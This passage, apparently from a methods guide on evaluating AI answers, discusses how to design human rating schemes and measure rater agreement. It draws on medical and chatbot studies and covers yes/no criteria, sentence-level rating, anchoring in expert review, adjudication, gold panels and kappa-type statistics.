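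Raters also need a way to say that they can't judge an answer. Without one, a person who doesn't know whether ibuprofen interacts with blood thinners has to guess or pick the middle category, so "mildly harmful" can mean either that the harm is minor or that the rater didn't know. The five-point scale that Bologna and colleagues used has the same weakness, because a physician could choose "neutral" for a half-right answer or for an unfamiliar topic. A "cannot judge" option should be separate from the scale. The analyst can then treat it as a missing rating, which Krippendorff's alpha allows, and send the answer to someone better qualified.

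Raters may use the option to skip hard answers, and agreement on the remaining easy ones will then look better than it should. Reporting how often each rater used it on each dimension helps readers detect this. The option should also be separate from "borderline", which is for a rater who understands the answer but thinks two categories fit.

### Yes/no criteria written for each question

General scales use the same wording for every answer. The alternative is to write a list of yes/no criteria for each question. For the ibuprofen question, the list might include "advises seeing a doctor if the pain lasts more than ten days" and "says that people on blood thinners can take ibuprofen as usual". Raters then only have to decide whether each description fits the answer, not how good the answer is.

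The best-known example is HealthBench, a test of medical AI that OpenAI released in 2025. *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote its 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which used HealthBench's criteria to grade Google's AI summaries, found that about 30% of the criteria described content to avoid. A "yes" on one of these lowers the answer's score, as with the blood thinner criterion above, so the codebook should remind raters to record only whether the content is present and let the formula handle the scoring.

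OpenAI also had physicians check whether answers met the criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, reanalysed 60,896 of these judgments by 186 physicians. They quote HealthBench's figure of 55% to 75% agreement between physicians, but find that physicians were unanimous on 77.5% of cases. The lower range probably refers to F1 scores, which they put at 0.57 to 0.73 across HealthBench's themes. *Does the Citation Matter?* found a similar F1 of 0.68 between physicians on a random sample of 3,000 judgments. The F1 between the physicians and GPT-4.1, which grades HealthBench, was slightly higher, at 0.71.

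The physicians judged a criterion met 77% of the time, so two of them would agree on about 65% of cases by chance. Their observed agreement of 77.5% therefore gives a kappa of only about 0.37, so yes/no questions don't guarantee agreement.

These figures are also weak evidence about criteria written for a single question, because the judgments cover only the 34 "consensus" criteria that HealthBench applies to many conversations, not the thousands that physicians wrote for individual ones. A consensus criterion has to be general, so it leaves more to the rater's judgment than a specific one such as "advises seeing a doctor if the pain lasts more than ten days". Raters could well agree more on specific criteria, but this data can't be used to test that.

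Borgohain and Mariathas also looked for the causes of disagreement. The criterion physicians were applying explained only 4% to 7% of the variation in whether they disagreed, and a physician's general strictness explained 2.4% of the variation in their labels. Missing context and ambiguous wording mattered more. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases when the conversation had either problem, compared with 13.2% when nothing was uncertain and 13.4% when only the medicine itself was uncertain.

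A developer can act on that result by using the codebook to tell raters what to assume about details a question leaves out, such as the person's age, dose and other medicines in the ibuprofen question. The gain is likely to be modest because missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that better criteria alone won't raise the ceiling on agreement. This goes a little too far, because the physicians were already using yes/no criteria that others had agreed on, so the data can't show how much lower agreement would have been with vague criteria.

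Direct comparisons of the two formats are scarcer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, reports that Mallinar and colleagues significantly improved agreement between raters by splitting general scales into yes/no criteria. In *RubricsTree* (2026), an automated grader of health advice agreed much better with six experts when it used yes/no criteria than when it scored answers against general principles (kappa 0.79 versus 0.43). That comparison doesn't test whether the experts would agree better with each other. *Autorubric* warns against treating yes/no as the default. Yes/no criteria often concern facts while scales concern matters of degree, so higher agreement on yes/no criteria may come from the easier subject rather than the format.

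Specific criteria take a lot of work to write. Sharma and colleagues spent more than 2,800 hours of human work on a set of 101 research questions with 2,593 criteria, or about 28 hours per question. One expert drafted each list of criteria, a second worked with the first to revise it, and a third reviewed the result. In their tests, adding short examples to the criteria raised agreement between people and AI judges by 1 to 4 points. Having a language model expand the criteria automatically lowered agreement by 15 to 22 points, probably because the additions changed the meaning.

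A list of criteria covers only the problems its writer foresaw. If nobody thought of blood thinners, the ibuprofen answer could meet every criterion and still be dangerous. Raters should therefore also give a general harmlessness rating, even if they agree on it less well.

### Rating the whole answer or its sentences

The remaining choice is whether to rate each sentence or the whole answer. A single sentence is easier to check, but some faults only show up when raters read the whole answer. Bologna and colleagues tested both in CQA-Eval, the most useful comparison available for medical answers.

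They took 100 real patient questions from the health app K Health and collected three answers to each, one from the app's physicians, one from GPT-4 and one from Llama 3.1. This made 300 question-answer pairs, but they later dropped four Llama answers that had been cut short. They hired six physicians with 3 to 15 years of patient care experience and divided them into two groups of three. Each group rated half of the pairs, using both designs in alternating blocks.

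In the whole-answer design, physicians rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed that the answer was correct, was relevant and communicated risks. In the sentence design, they made the same judgments about up to six randomly chosen sentences, each highlighted within the full answer. Bologna and colleagues measured agreement with Randolph's kappa, which sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of categories.

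| Dimension | Randolph's kappa, whole answer | Randolph's kappa, sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.88 to 0.90 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.29 to 0.32 |
| Communicating risks | 0.24 | 0.27 to 0.43 |

The two sentence-level figures come from different ways of handling the ratings. One merges the ratings into three categories and measures agreement on each sentence. The other combines them into a yes/no verdict on the answer. One incorrect sentence makes the whole answer incorrect, one relevant sentence makes it relevant, and the same applies to risks. The whole-answer figures use three categories.

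These figures are not strictly comparable, because the agreement expected by chance changes with the number of categories. A kappa of 0.32 means that raters agreed 66% of the time if there were two categories, but only 55% if there were three. The gap for relevance is too large to be explained by the number of categories, since the whole-answer kappa of 0.71 corresponds to 81% agreement. For communicating risks, the gain from rating sentences could be anything from trivial to substantial, and Bologna and colleagues sensibly draw no conclusion from it.

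In the sentence design, average correctness was between 0.93 and 0.99 out of 1 for all three sources of answers, and Randolph's kappa doesn't fall when ratings are this skewed. The physicians may well have been more consistent about the correctness of sentences, but there were too few errors to tell whether they agree on which sentences are wrong.

The low agreement on relevance makes sense, because a sentence of background can be useful in one answer and padding in another, and hardly any single sentence could meet the criterion "addresses all the concerns in the question". Communication of risks is hard to rate in both designs because the rater has to notice what is missing. Bologna and colleagues suggest a checklist of risks, which would give raters yes/no criteria for each question.

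Rating sentences took an average of 460 seconds per answer, compared with 239 for rating whole answers. The physicians found rating sentences harder and more mentally demanding, but less frustrating, and were about equally confident in both designs. On six pairs that each physician rated twice, physicians repeated their own correctness ratings 97% of the time for whole answers and 86% for sentences. This is the reverse of the pattern between physicians, but six pairs are too few to support a conclusion.

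Bologna and colleagues propose rating three sentences instead of six, which would take about as long as rating the whole answer. Ratings based on three sentences had a correlation above 0.8 with those based on all six. This correlation is high partly because the three sentences are among the six, and it would be about 0.7 even if the ratings of different sentences were unrelated. Stronger evidence is that the physicians' ratings from three sentences varied less than their whole-answer ratings for correctness and risks, and only slightly more for relevance.

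Rating a random sample of each answer's sentences works for averages over many answers, but it can easily miss a rare dangerous sentence. If an eight-sentence answer has one such sentence, a random sample of three will include it 37.5% of the time, and a sample of six 75%. For harmlessness, a better compromise is to have raters read the whole answer, give it one label and highlight the sentence that decided the label. When two raters disagree, the highlights show whether one of them missed the sentence or both saw it and judged it differently.

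The choice of unit also changed which answers looked best.

| Dimension and design | GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, whole answer | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| Correctness, sentences | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Relevance, whole answer | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| Relevance, sentences | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Communicating risks, whole answer | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| Communicating risks, sentences | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.29 |

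The physicians' answers ranked last on correctness when raters judged whole answers, but first when they judged individual sentences. These answers were also the shortest, and Bologna and colleagues suspect that whole-answer raters mistook length for quality. They therefore prefer sentence ratings for ranking systems, particularly on correctness. But whole-answer raters may have marked the short answers down for leaving out something important, which sentence ratings can't reveal. The codebook's definition of correctness didn't include completeness, so this would still be a mistake, though an understandable one. Rating completeness separately would help distinguish the two explanations.

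On this evidence, sentence ratings are better for correctness when individual errors matter, and whole-answer ratings are better for relevance. The study did not cover clarity, but whole-answer ratings are probably better for that too, since a reader needs the sentences to work together.

### The danger of tightening a codebook until raters agree

After a pilot, teams usually discuss the disagreements, add rules to the codebook and try again. This generally raises agreement, but it can also produce rules that work for the people who took part in the discussion and mean little to anyone else.

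Lee and colleagues tested this by having their six pairs of researchers develop codebooks separately. Every pair rated chatbot replies from 1 to 5 for appropriateness, information content and humanlikeness, starting from the same one-line definitions. After each set of 50 replies, a pair had half an hour to agree on rules for the cases they had rated differently. The target was an average linearly weighted kappa of 0.7.

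Two pairs rated the same 50 replies repeatedly, in a new order each time, until they reached the target, and then did the same with a second set. Their agreement dropped when they moved to the second set, so part of their earlier success came from practice on replies they had already discussed. The other four pairs rated new replies every time, and none of them reached 0.7.

Researchers agreed more with their own partner than with members of other pairs because the pairs followed different written rules. For humanlikeness, Groups 3 and 6 judged the reply by itself, while Groups 4 and 5 considered whether it suited the conversation. One version of the chatbot BlenderBot 2 therefore averaged 4.61 and 4.79 with the first two groups but 2.42 and 3.16 with the others. For information content, Group 4 ranked GPT-3's replies first of ten sources, and Group 6 ranked them ninth. These differences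 would not have been apparent from one group's results alone.

The differences carried over to crowd workers who used the finished codebooks. For Groups 3 to 6, the average kappa for humanlikeness was 0.37 between workers with the same codebook and 0.22 between workers with different ones. The figures for information content were 0.31 and 0.22. For appropriateness they were much closer, at 0.42 and 0.38, because every group had independently decided that an appropriate reply must make sense in context. Groups don't always define a dimension differently, but they are likely to when its name has several reasonable meanings.

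The problem is probably smaller in a well-prepared project than it was in this study. Lee and colleagues deliberately kept the starting definitions bare, the researchers had all co-written the paper, and the replies were short. However, long answers give raters more features to disagree about, and so more chances to invent rules.

The most tempting rules replace a judgment with a count. Group 2, for example, rated information content partly by length and counted four or more sentences as long. Two strangers could apply that rule consistently, but it rewards padding. A developer should add a rule only if it follows from the purpose of the dimension, not merely because it settles disagreements between raters. Rating answers over 300 words as partly clear fails this test, but letting the worst statement decide the harmlessness rating passes, because one dangerous sentence is enough to hurt someone.

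It can also be hard to tell whether a revision has helped. Jahan and colleagues asked five people to decide which prompts needed a long answer, refined the definition using their feedback, and ran a second round. Gwet's AC1 fell from 0.65 to 0.55. But the second round used longer questions from another source, so the score may have fallen because the questions were harder, even if the new definition was better. Having different raters apply each version to the same mixed set of new answers would separate the two effects.

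Lee and colleagues recommend recording the discussions that produce each rule, so that outsiders can judge whether the rule makes sense. Qualified raters who took no part in writing the codebook should then test it on new answers. If they agree with each other but not with the original raters, the codebook probably depends on unwritten rules.

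## Having experts check each other's ratings

Once outside raters can apply the codebook, the project has to decide how many answers a second expert will review and whether that expert sees the first rating. The five common arrangements differ in how much expert time they take and in what the resulting reliability figure means. The table below estimates the time for 1,000 answers at four minutes per rating, about what physicians needed for a long medical answer. It assumes that checking a rating takes as long as making one.

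| Arrangement | Ratings | Hours | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double rating of every answer | 2,000 | 133 | How often two experts agree, and on which answers they don't |
| Double rating of 200 answers, with the other 800 split | 1,200 | 80 | An estimate of how often two experts agree |
| Expert check of 100 ratings | 1,100 | 73 | How often a second expert changes a rating they can see |
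| Double rating of every answer, with a third rater for the 15% in dispute | 2,150 | 143 | A final rating for nearly every answer |
| Gold panel of three experts for 100 answers, which both raters also rate | 1,400 | 93, plus discussion | How closely each rater matches the panel |

### Double rating

In double rating, two experts rate the same answer without seeing each other's rating. Both use the same codebook, but each gets the answers in a separately shuffled order. Their ratings are compared only after both have finished. Doing this for every answer doubles the cost but finds every disagreement between the two experts. *Review of double marking research* (2014), which covers school exams, reports that adding a second examiner brought the main gain in reliability and that a third or fourth added less.

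Two experts can save time by both rating only a subset of the answers and splitting the rest. They first rate the same 200 randomly chosen answers. If they agree well enough, each rates half of the remaining 800. If they don't, they revise the codebook and test it on a new subset, much as the two tax experts did.

A shared subset gives an estimate of how often the experts would disagree on the other answers, but it doesn't correct those ratings. If the experts disagree on 15% of the shared answers, a second rating would differ for about 120 of the 800 answers that only one of them rated, though the estimate doesn't show which ones. It also assumes that each expert's standards stay the same over time. Mixing another 50 shared answers into later batches, without telling the experts which ones they are, would help reveal any drift.

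*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) used both versions. Five AI models answered 3,800 questions from medical flashcards, each with one gap to fill. Ten physicians independently judged the answers to the same 200 questions as correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise. Nine of them then divided the other 3,600 questions, with two physicians rating each.

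Averaged over all 45 pairs of physicians, exact agreement on the 200 shared questions was 84.1% and kappa was 0.61. PABAK, which with two categories is twice the exact agreement minus 1, was 0.68. Skewed ratings widened the gap between agreement and kappa for the weakest models. On Gemma 3 4B, which was right only 14% of the time, exact agreement was 89.1% but kappa was 0.62. The physicians had a reference answer, and experts judging a long answer without one would probably agree less.

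The disagreement rate on the shared questions predicted the rate on the rest well. Physicians disagreed on 15.9% of the shared answers, and 15.4% of the 18,000 other answers had no majority after two ratings. The two percentages count abstentions differently, so they are not strictly comparable, but a developer would hope to see a random subset match the rest this closely.

### Why a checker tends to confirm the first rating

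In an expert check, one expert rates every answer. A second expert then reads some of the answers with their ratings and confirms or changes each rating. Two people judge these answers, as in double rating, but the second judgment is not independent of the first, because seeing a rating can pull the second expert toward it. Psychologists call this effect anchoring.

The clearest measurement of how seeing the original mark affects a second marker comes from school exams. In *Agreement between outcomes from different double marking models*, Vidal Rodeiro (2007) had two senior examiners re-mark 200 Classical Greek scripts. Each examiner marked 100 scripts with the original marks and comments removed and the other 100 with them visible, so every script was re-marked once each way. On a 60-mark scale, the examiners gave exactly the original mark to 17% of the scripts when they couldn't see it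 and to 50% when they could. Weighted kappa rose from 0.81 to 0.93. Murphy (1979), in *Removing the marks from examination scripts before remarking them*, also found a considerable difference of this kind.

Vidal Rodeiro offers two explanations. The examiners may have deferred to the first mark, or the comments may have pointed them to things they would otherwise have missed. The check would be useful only if the second explanation is right.

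*Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) helps separate the two, because its reviewers saw labels without any reasoning. Five trained students worked on the grammatical structure of 360 sentences. For each sentence, one student wrote an analysis from scratch and another reviewed it, while two more students each corrected the output of a different automatic parser. Nobody told the reviewers where an analysis came from. Both parsers matched the human-written version on about 82% of words. But each matched the corrected version of its own output on 88% or 89%, and the corrected version of the other parser's output on only 84% or 85%. So the reviewers' final choices depended partly on which parser's output they saw.

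Anchoring also lowered quality. When the fifth student compared the finished versions without knowing their sources, they preferred the human-written one in 58% to 64% of disagreements about sentence structure. The effect remained even though the review form required reviewers to take an action to approve a word, rather than letting them skip it.

The size of the effect depends on the kind of error. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants caught 82% of misspelled figures and about 77% of figures copied from the wrong cell, but only 31% of errors that took an understanding of the rules to spot. Someone checking ratings of the ibuprofen answer might notice a rating in the wrong column but miss the drug interaction.

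That 31% includes mistakes some participants would have made without a suggested figure, and Beck and colleagues can't separate these from anchoring because every participant saw one. On one table, only 21% of participants accepted a correct suggestion, which looks like confusion about the rules rather than deference. The evidence on effort is better because the researchers varied it at random. Participants rejected fewer figures, both right and wrong, when they had to supply the right figure for each one they rejected. A form that asks for a reason only when the checker changes a rating will probably discourage changes too, so it should ask for a reason either way.

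Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues found that people checking how others had coded survey responses missed at least half of the errors when they could see the original code. AI judges have a similar weakness. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), giving them information that included an earlier label cut the share of errors they corrected from 22% to 11%.

Anchoring isn't always this strong. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), students corrected many of the labels a model suggested and seemed less prone to accept its errors. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports that the pull toward a proposed label varied with how ambiguous the image was. None of these experiments involved ratings of long answers, but such ratings often leave room for doubt, so experts who check them may be anchored too.

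Final ratings can still be good when the checker sees the original rating. *Research into alternative marking review processes for exams* (2015), by Ofqual, England's exam regulator, compared ways of reviewing disputed marks, using 32 examiners. Marks were closer to the estimated true score when the reviewer could see the original mark than when a single examiner re-marked blind. This makes sense because the review draws on two people's judgments, while a blind re-mark replaces one person's judgment with another's. The best results came from two examiners who marked blind and then settled their differences together, although the advantage over a review with the original mark visible was only about 5% to 6% of scripts.

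A project can have the checker rate the answer blind and submit that rating, then see the first expert's rating and revise their own if they wish. The project keeps all three ratings, using the two blind ones to measure agreement and the revised one to improve the data. This may add little time, because Vidal Rodeiro's examiners marked five or six scripts an hour whether or not they could see the original marks.

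### What a change rate can show

Suppose one expert has rated 1,000 answers for harmlessness. A checker draws 100 of the ratings at random, reads each with its answer, and changes 4. The change rate is 4%, with a 95% interval of about 1.6% to 9.8%. The interval is calculated with the Wilson method, which works well for rates near zero and which Philipp and colleagues also used for their accuracy figures. If the checker reviewed all 1,000 ratings, they would probably change between 16 and 98.

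If the checker had changed none of the 100 ratings, the upper limit would still be about 3%. A checker who would change 3% of all the ratings has roughly a 5% chance of changing none in a sample of 100 (0.97^100 ≈ 0.048). The two-sided Wilson interval gives a slightly higher upper limit of 3.7%.

These intervals account for sampling error but not for errors that the checker misses. If the checker misses half of the errors, as Lyberg and colleagues found, and every change is right, a 4% change rate means an 8% error rate, with an interval from about 3% to 20%. A 4% change rate also doesn't mean that two experts agree 96% of the time, because agreement has to be measured with blind ratings.

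A project can estimate how many errors its checker misses by planting some deliberately wrong ratings among those under review and removing them afterwards. Ten planted ratings are enough to expose a checker who confirms everything, but too few to measure the miss rate well. If the checker catches 5 of the 10, the 95% confidence interval for the share caught runs from 24% to 76%.

The direction of the changes also matters. Suppose the first expert had called 95 of the 100 sampled answers harmless and 5 harmful. If all 4 changes were from harmless to harmful, and the checker was right, the first expert missed 4 of the 9 harmful answers. A developer who saw only the 4% change rate would think the harmlessness ratings were reliable.

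### Sampling more of the rare category

A random sample of ratings contains few rare cases, so many projects include more of them. Raad, Morssy and colleagues (2026) did this in *UDHRBench*, which tests whether answers from four AI systems respect the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Two annotators, who had also written the questions, divided 4,496 answers between them and labelled each as aligned, partially aligned, misaligned or not applicable. Each then reviewed 135 of the answers the other had labelled, 270 in all. They chose these so that at least a third were misaligned, compared with a quarter of the full set.

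The annotators agreed on 81.9% of the 270 answers. The reported kappa of 0.801 is quadratically weighted, and unweighted kappa would be about 0.7 for any plausible mix of labels. Raad and colleagues call the procedure a cross-review and don't state whether the second annotator could see the first label. If they could, anchoring probably inflated both the agreement rate and the reported kappa.

Suppose the first expert called 50 of 1,000 answers harmful. A random sample of 100 would include only about 5 of them, too few to show whether a second expert agrees about harm. The developer instead oversamples harmful answers, taking all 50 that the first expert called harmful and 50 that they called harmless. The second expert rates all 100 without seeing the first expert's ratings.

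| | Balanced sample of 100 | Scaled up to all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Both say harmful | 40 | 40 |
| Only the first expert says harmful | 10 | 10 |
| Only the second expert says harmful | 2 | 38 |
| Both say harmless | 48 | 912 |
| Exact agreement | 88% | 95% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The right-hand column multiplies the harmless answers by 19, because the 50 in the sample represent 950. Kappa falls from 0.76 in the balanced sample to an estimated 0.60 for the answers the system normally produces, so a report should state the sampling rule beside either figure. In UDHRBench, the share of misaligned answers rose only from a quarter to a third or somewhat more, so the change probably affected kappa much less.

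Scaling up also magnifies the effect of chance, because the 38 answers in the right-hand column are extrapolated from only 2 answers in the sample. The scaled kappa would be 0.72 if the second expert had called 1 of the 50 harmless answers harmful instead of 2, and 0.51 if they had called 3 harmful. A developer who needs the scaled figure should therefore draw many more than 50 answers from the common category. The second expert should also not know how the developer chose the sample, because someone who expects half the answers to be harmful may be more likely to call an answer harmful.

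### Settling disagreements

When experts disagree about an answer, adjudication means they either discuss it until they agree on a final rating or pass it to another rater to decide. Averaging their ratings is simpler but often makes little sense. If one expert calls the ibuprofen answer harmless and the other calls it seriously harmful, the average is "mildly harmful", which neither of them believes. Vidal Rodeiro cites an argument that the further apart two marks are, the more likely it is that one examiner has seen something the other missed. When a principal examiner settled 16 disputed Greek scripts, only 4 of the final marks equalled the average of the two earlier marks.

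Discussion can improve ratings, but agreement afterwards is not evidence of reliability. Two experts who discuss every disagreement until they settle it will finish with 100% agreement and a kappa of 1, whether they initially disagreed on 6 of 100 answers or 40. One expert may also have deferred to the more senior one without being persuaded. *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery* (2025) warns that annotators tend to agree with their reviewers.

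A developer who plans to give the codebook to new raters needs to know how often people agree before they discuss their ratings. This can be calculated only from the original ratings, so the project should never overwrite them. Each answer needs separate fields for the two original ratings, the final rating and the reason for any change.

A project can measure how reliable the discussions are by having two pairs of experts rate the same answers. Each pair settles its own disagreements, and the project compares the two sets of final ratings. This takes four ratings per answer, so it is only practical for a small sample.

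Review without discussion can also remove mistakes while keeping the ratings independent. In another part of their study, Berzak and colleagues had two students analyse each of 300 newspaper sentences from scratch, and two more students each correct one of the versions. Agreement between the two versions on how words connect rose from 88.3% to 90.3% after the corrections. The reviewers worked separately and no one compared the versions until the end, so the gain can't come from compromise. Berzak and colleagues attribute it to the removal of errors.

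Philipp and colleagues resolved disagreements with an additional rater instead of discussion. After two ratings, 2,770 of the 18,000 answers outside the shared set had no majority. A rating from this additional rater, the tenth physician, resolved 2,537 of them (91.6%).

The 91.6% figure means that the procedure leaves few answers without a label, but it is not evidence that the final labels are right. With two categories, a third vote nearly always creates a majority, and even a coin flip would have resolved every split between "correct" and "incorrect". The figure mainly reflects how rarely the tenth physician abstained.

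The tenth physician's ratings also created 120 new ties. This physician rated all five answers to a question whenever any of them lacked a majority. If one of the first two physicians had abstained on an answer, the other's single vote had counted as a majority, and an opposing vote from the tenth physician turned it into a tie. A dataset should record how many votes support each final label, so that users can exclude labels with too few.

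Relying on a single adjudicator also makes the benchmark depend on one person's standards. The tenth physician cast the deciding vote on about 14% of the final labels outside the shared set, where the first two physicians disagreed. If that physician was unusually strict, the labels on the most contested answers are unusually strict too. Sharing the role among several physicians would have reduced this risk without requiring more ratings.

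### Comparing raters with a gold panel

A gold panel is a small group of senior experts whose ratings serve as the standard. The panel members rate a set of answers independently, discuss their differences and agree on a final rating for each answer. The other raters then rate the same answers without seeing the panel's ratings, and researchers count how often each rater matches the panel's final ratings. This shows whether a rater applies the codebook as the panel does, but not whether the panel is right, since its members can all make the same mistake. Researchers should also report how often the panel members agreed before the discussion, because a rater can hardly be expected to match the panel more closely than its members matched each other.

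Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour*, used a gold panel to check ratings of AI responses to people seeking counselling. They wanted to know whether the responses help people think and cope for themselves or do it for them. Three clinical experts wrote a scheme with 20 attributes and agreed on the gold ratings. Seven graduate trainees in clinical psychology then applied the scheme independently in two rounds, each giving up to 400 scores per round. Between rounds, they attended a workshop on their disagreements.

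In the second round, the six reviewers the project kept matched the panel on 78.8% of scores and each other on 75.6%. For six of the attributes, Badawi and colleagues counted certain neighbouring scores as a match. Without this allowance, the reviewers matched each other on 69.3% of scores.

Reviewers usually agree with a panel more often than with each other, because a consensus smooths out individual quirks. Among Philipp and colleagues' physicians, the mean kappa was 0.61 between pairs and 0.71 when each physician was compared with the majority view of the other nine. A report should therefore state whether it gives agreement with a gold panel or agreement between two raters.

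Badawi and colleagues dropped the seventh reviewer, whose agreement with the panel fell from 69.9% to 69.0% while everyone else's improved. They used the same second-round scores to choose the reviewers and to report their agreement, which slightly inflates the result. Including the seventh reviewer would lower the mean from 78.8% to 77.4%. They could have avoided this by choosing the reviewers after the second round and measuring their agreement on a third set.

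The six reviewers improved by an average of 4.6 percentage points between rounds, which Badawi and colleagues take as evidence that the workshop worked. It may well have, but the rounds used different material, and the second set could have been easier.

Agreement with the panel was lowest on five yes/no warning flags, at 73.3%. Unclear wording is a more likely cause than the kappa paradox, which Badawi and colleagues blame, because some of the flags, such as whether a response assumes the user's underlying experience, require a good deal of interpretation. The paradox affects kappa, but the 73.3% is plain agreement. The flags weren't rare either, since the average response set off more than half of them.

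Human evaluation cost $10,528 and took 218 hours. Writing the manual, calibrating the experts and training the reviewers accounted for $4,000 and 55 hours of that. Much of this is a one-time cost, because a project can reuse the gold ratings to train and test later reviewers, as long as it keeps the test answers out of the training.

The panel's rating was the reviewers' most common choice, or tied for it, on 84.1% of items. On the rest, another rating was more common. The reviewers who chose it may have made the same mistake, or the manual may have led them to a reading that its authors didn't intend. The panel should reread the manual with those items in mind before counting them as reviewer errors.

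## Measuring raw, near and category-by-category agreement

The most direct way to compare two sets of blind ratings of the same answers is to count the matches or average the differences between scores. These measures need no model of chance agreement, so they are easy to explain and don't drop sharply when ratings are skewed. But on skewed ratings they can look excellent even if the raters were guessing.

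### Exact agreement, within-one agreement and mean absolute difference

Exact agreement is the share of answers with matching ratings. It suits labels where any mismatch matters, such as a label used to decide whether to block an answer. It is crude on an ordered scale because it gives no credit for near misses.

With three or more raters, the researcher also has to define agreement. Vanbelle and colleagues list three options: require all the raters to agree, require a majority to agree, or average the agreement over every pair of raters. The pairwise average is the most common choice. Suppose three raters label 100 answers harmless or harmful and are unanimous on 70. Agreement is 70% if all the raters must agree. It is 100% if a majority is enough, because at least two of three raters always match when there are only two labels. The pairwise average is 80%, because one pair in three still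 matches on each of the other 30 answers. A report of "80% agreement" among three raters therefore needs to state which definition it used.

Within-one agreement is the share of answers on which two ratings differ by at most one step. It is useful on scales of five or more points, where neighboring categories are hard to tell apart. It is too lenient on short scales. Two raters who pick at random, using every category equally often, agree within one step on 52% of answers on a five-point scale and 78% on a three-point scale. A rater who gives every answer the middle category of a three-point scale has perfect within-one agreement with any other rater.

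Mean absolute difference is the average gap between the two ratings, ignoring which one is higher. It is measured in points on the scale, and larger gaps raise it more than small ones. But many small gaps can give the same average as a few large ones. A one-point gap on 20 of 100 answers gives 0.20, and so does a four-point gap on 5 of them, though the second would be far more worrying on a harm scale. Its meaning also depends on the length of the scale, because 0.4 points is a tenth of the distance from 1 to 5 but a fifth of the distance from 1 to 3.

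The average difference with its sign is also worth reporting, because ignoring the direction of the gaps hides differences in strictness. In the study by Piccioli and colleagues, the two tax experts differed on 10 of 28 issues when they scored generality. Their averages were 4.75 and 4.32, so the second expert must have given the lower score on at least eight of those ten. They mostly disagreed about how strict to be, which a short discussion of borderline cases might fix.

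### When raters use only the top of the scale

Two hypothetical raters score clarity from 1 to 5 without reading the answers. Each gives a random 90% of the answers a 5 and the rest a 4. A second pair reads carefully and uses the whole scale. Out of 100 answers, the careful raters match on 70, differ by one point on 26 and by two points on 4.

| Raters | Exact agreement | Within-one agreement | Mean absolute difference |
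|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing, with 4s and 5s only | 82% | 100% | 0.18 |
| Careful, with the whole scale | 70% | 96% | 0.34 |

The guessers do better on all three measures. This is almost inevitable, because two people who use only 4 and 5 can never differ by more than a point.

The tax experts' scores for the form of the summaries have the same pattern. The mean absolute difference was only 0.21. But if the experts had given the same numbers of 4s and 5s at random, they would have agreed on about 81% of the summaries, slightly more than the actual 78.6%. These figures are therefore not evidence that the experts read every summary closely, though they may well have done so.

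A researcher can check for this by shuffling one rater's scores among the answers and recalculating each measure. If the real figures are hardly better than the shuffled ones, the ratings provide little evidence that the raters agree on which answers are better. The raters may still agree that nearly all the answers are good, which could be all the developer needs to know.

### Three experts and a maternal-health chatbot

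*Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports distance measures and weighted kappa for the same ratings. Three medical professionals independently rated 59 chatbot answers to real questions from users of a pregnancy information service in India. Eighteen answers received three ratings, 25 received two, and 16 received one. For the same number of ratings, this covers more answers than having all three professionals rate every answer, but leaves fewer ratings for measuring agreement.

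The comparison uses a scale from 1 (best) to 3. For the distance measures, Jha and colleagues compared each expert's score with the average score of the other experts who rated the same answer. They calculated quadratically weighted kappa for each pair of experts, then averaged the three values, giving more weight to pairs with more answers in common.

| Dimension | Mean absolute difference | Within half a point | Weighted kappa | Range across pairs |
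|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.27 | 78% | 0.45 | 0.34 to 0.70 |
| Communication quality | 0.41 | 72% | 0.14 | −0.04 to 0.19 |
| Localization (language and cultural fit) | 0.27 | 75% | 0.37 | 0.09 to 0.60 |

On communication quality, the experts came within half a point of each other 72% of the time, yet kappa was only 0.14. Jha and colleagues explain that small, consistent differences over borderline answers can lower kappa while the scores stay numerically close. That can happen, but a mean absolute difference of 0.41 is not clearly close on a scale that spans only two points. Suppose each expert had scored at random, giving 70% of the answers a 1 and the rest a 2. With the same mix of two and three raters per answer, the mean absolute difference would be 0.42, and about 69% of scores would fall within half a point. If the real scores were about that concentrated, the distance measures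 show no more agreement than random scoring would, and the low kappa is the fairer summary.

Jha and colleagues attribute the low agreement to the subjectivity of tone, clarity and alarmism. They note that an AI judge's kappa with the experts on this dimension was also only 0.045. This is weak support, because they calculated the judge's communication score by averaging its scores for completeness and tone, which are different qualities. The experts more likely disagreed because they had to rate readability, jargon, logical flow and conciseness with one score, and may have weighed them differently.

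Comparing an expert with an average also creates false matches. If two experts give an answer a 1 and a 3, their average is 2, so a third expert who gives it a 2 counts as a perfect match even though no two of the three experts agree. Averages can hide serious problems too. Jha and colleagues counted a safety issue as serious when the experts' mean score was at least 2.5, and found none in the 59 answers. But scores of 3, 3 and 1 average 2.33, so an answer could go uncounted even if two of three experts gave it the worst score. For a rare and serious category, it is safer to look at the individual labels.

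### Agreement on each category

In 1990, in a companion to their paper on the paradoxes of kappa, Cicchetti and Feinstein proposed measuring agreement separately for each category. The formula is:

2 × (answers that both raters put in the category) / (Rater A's total for the category + Rater B's total)

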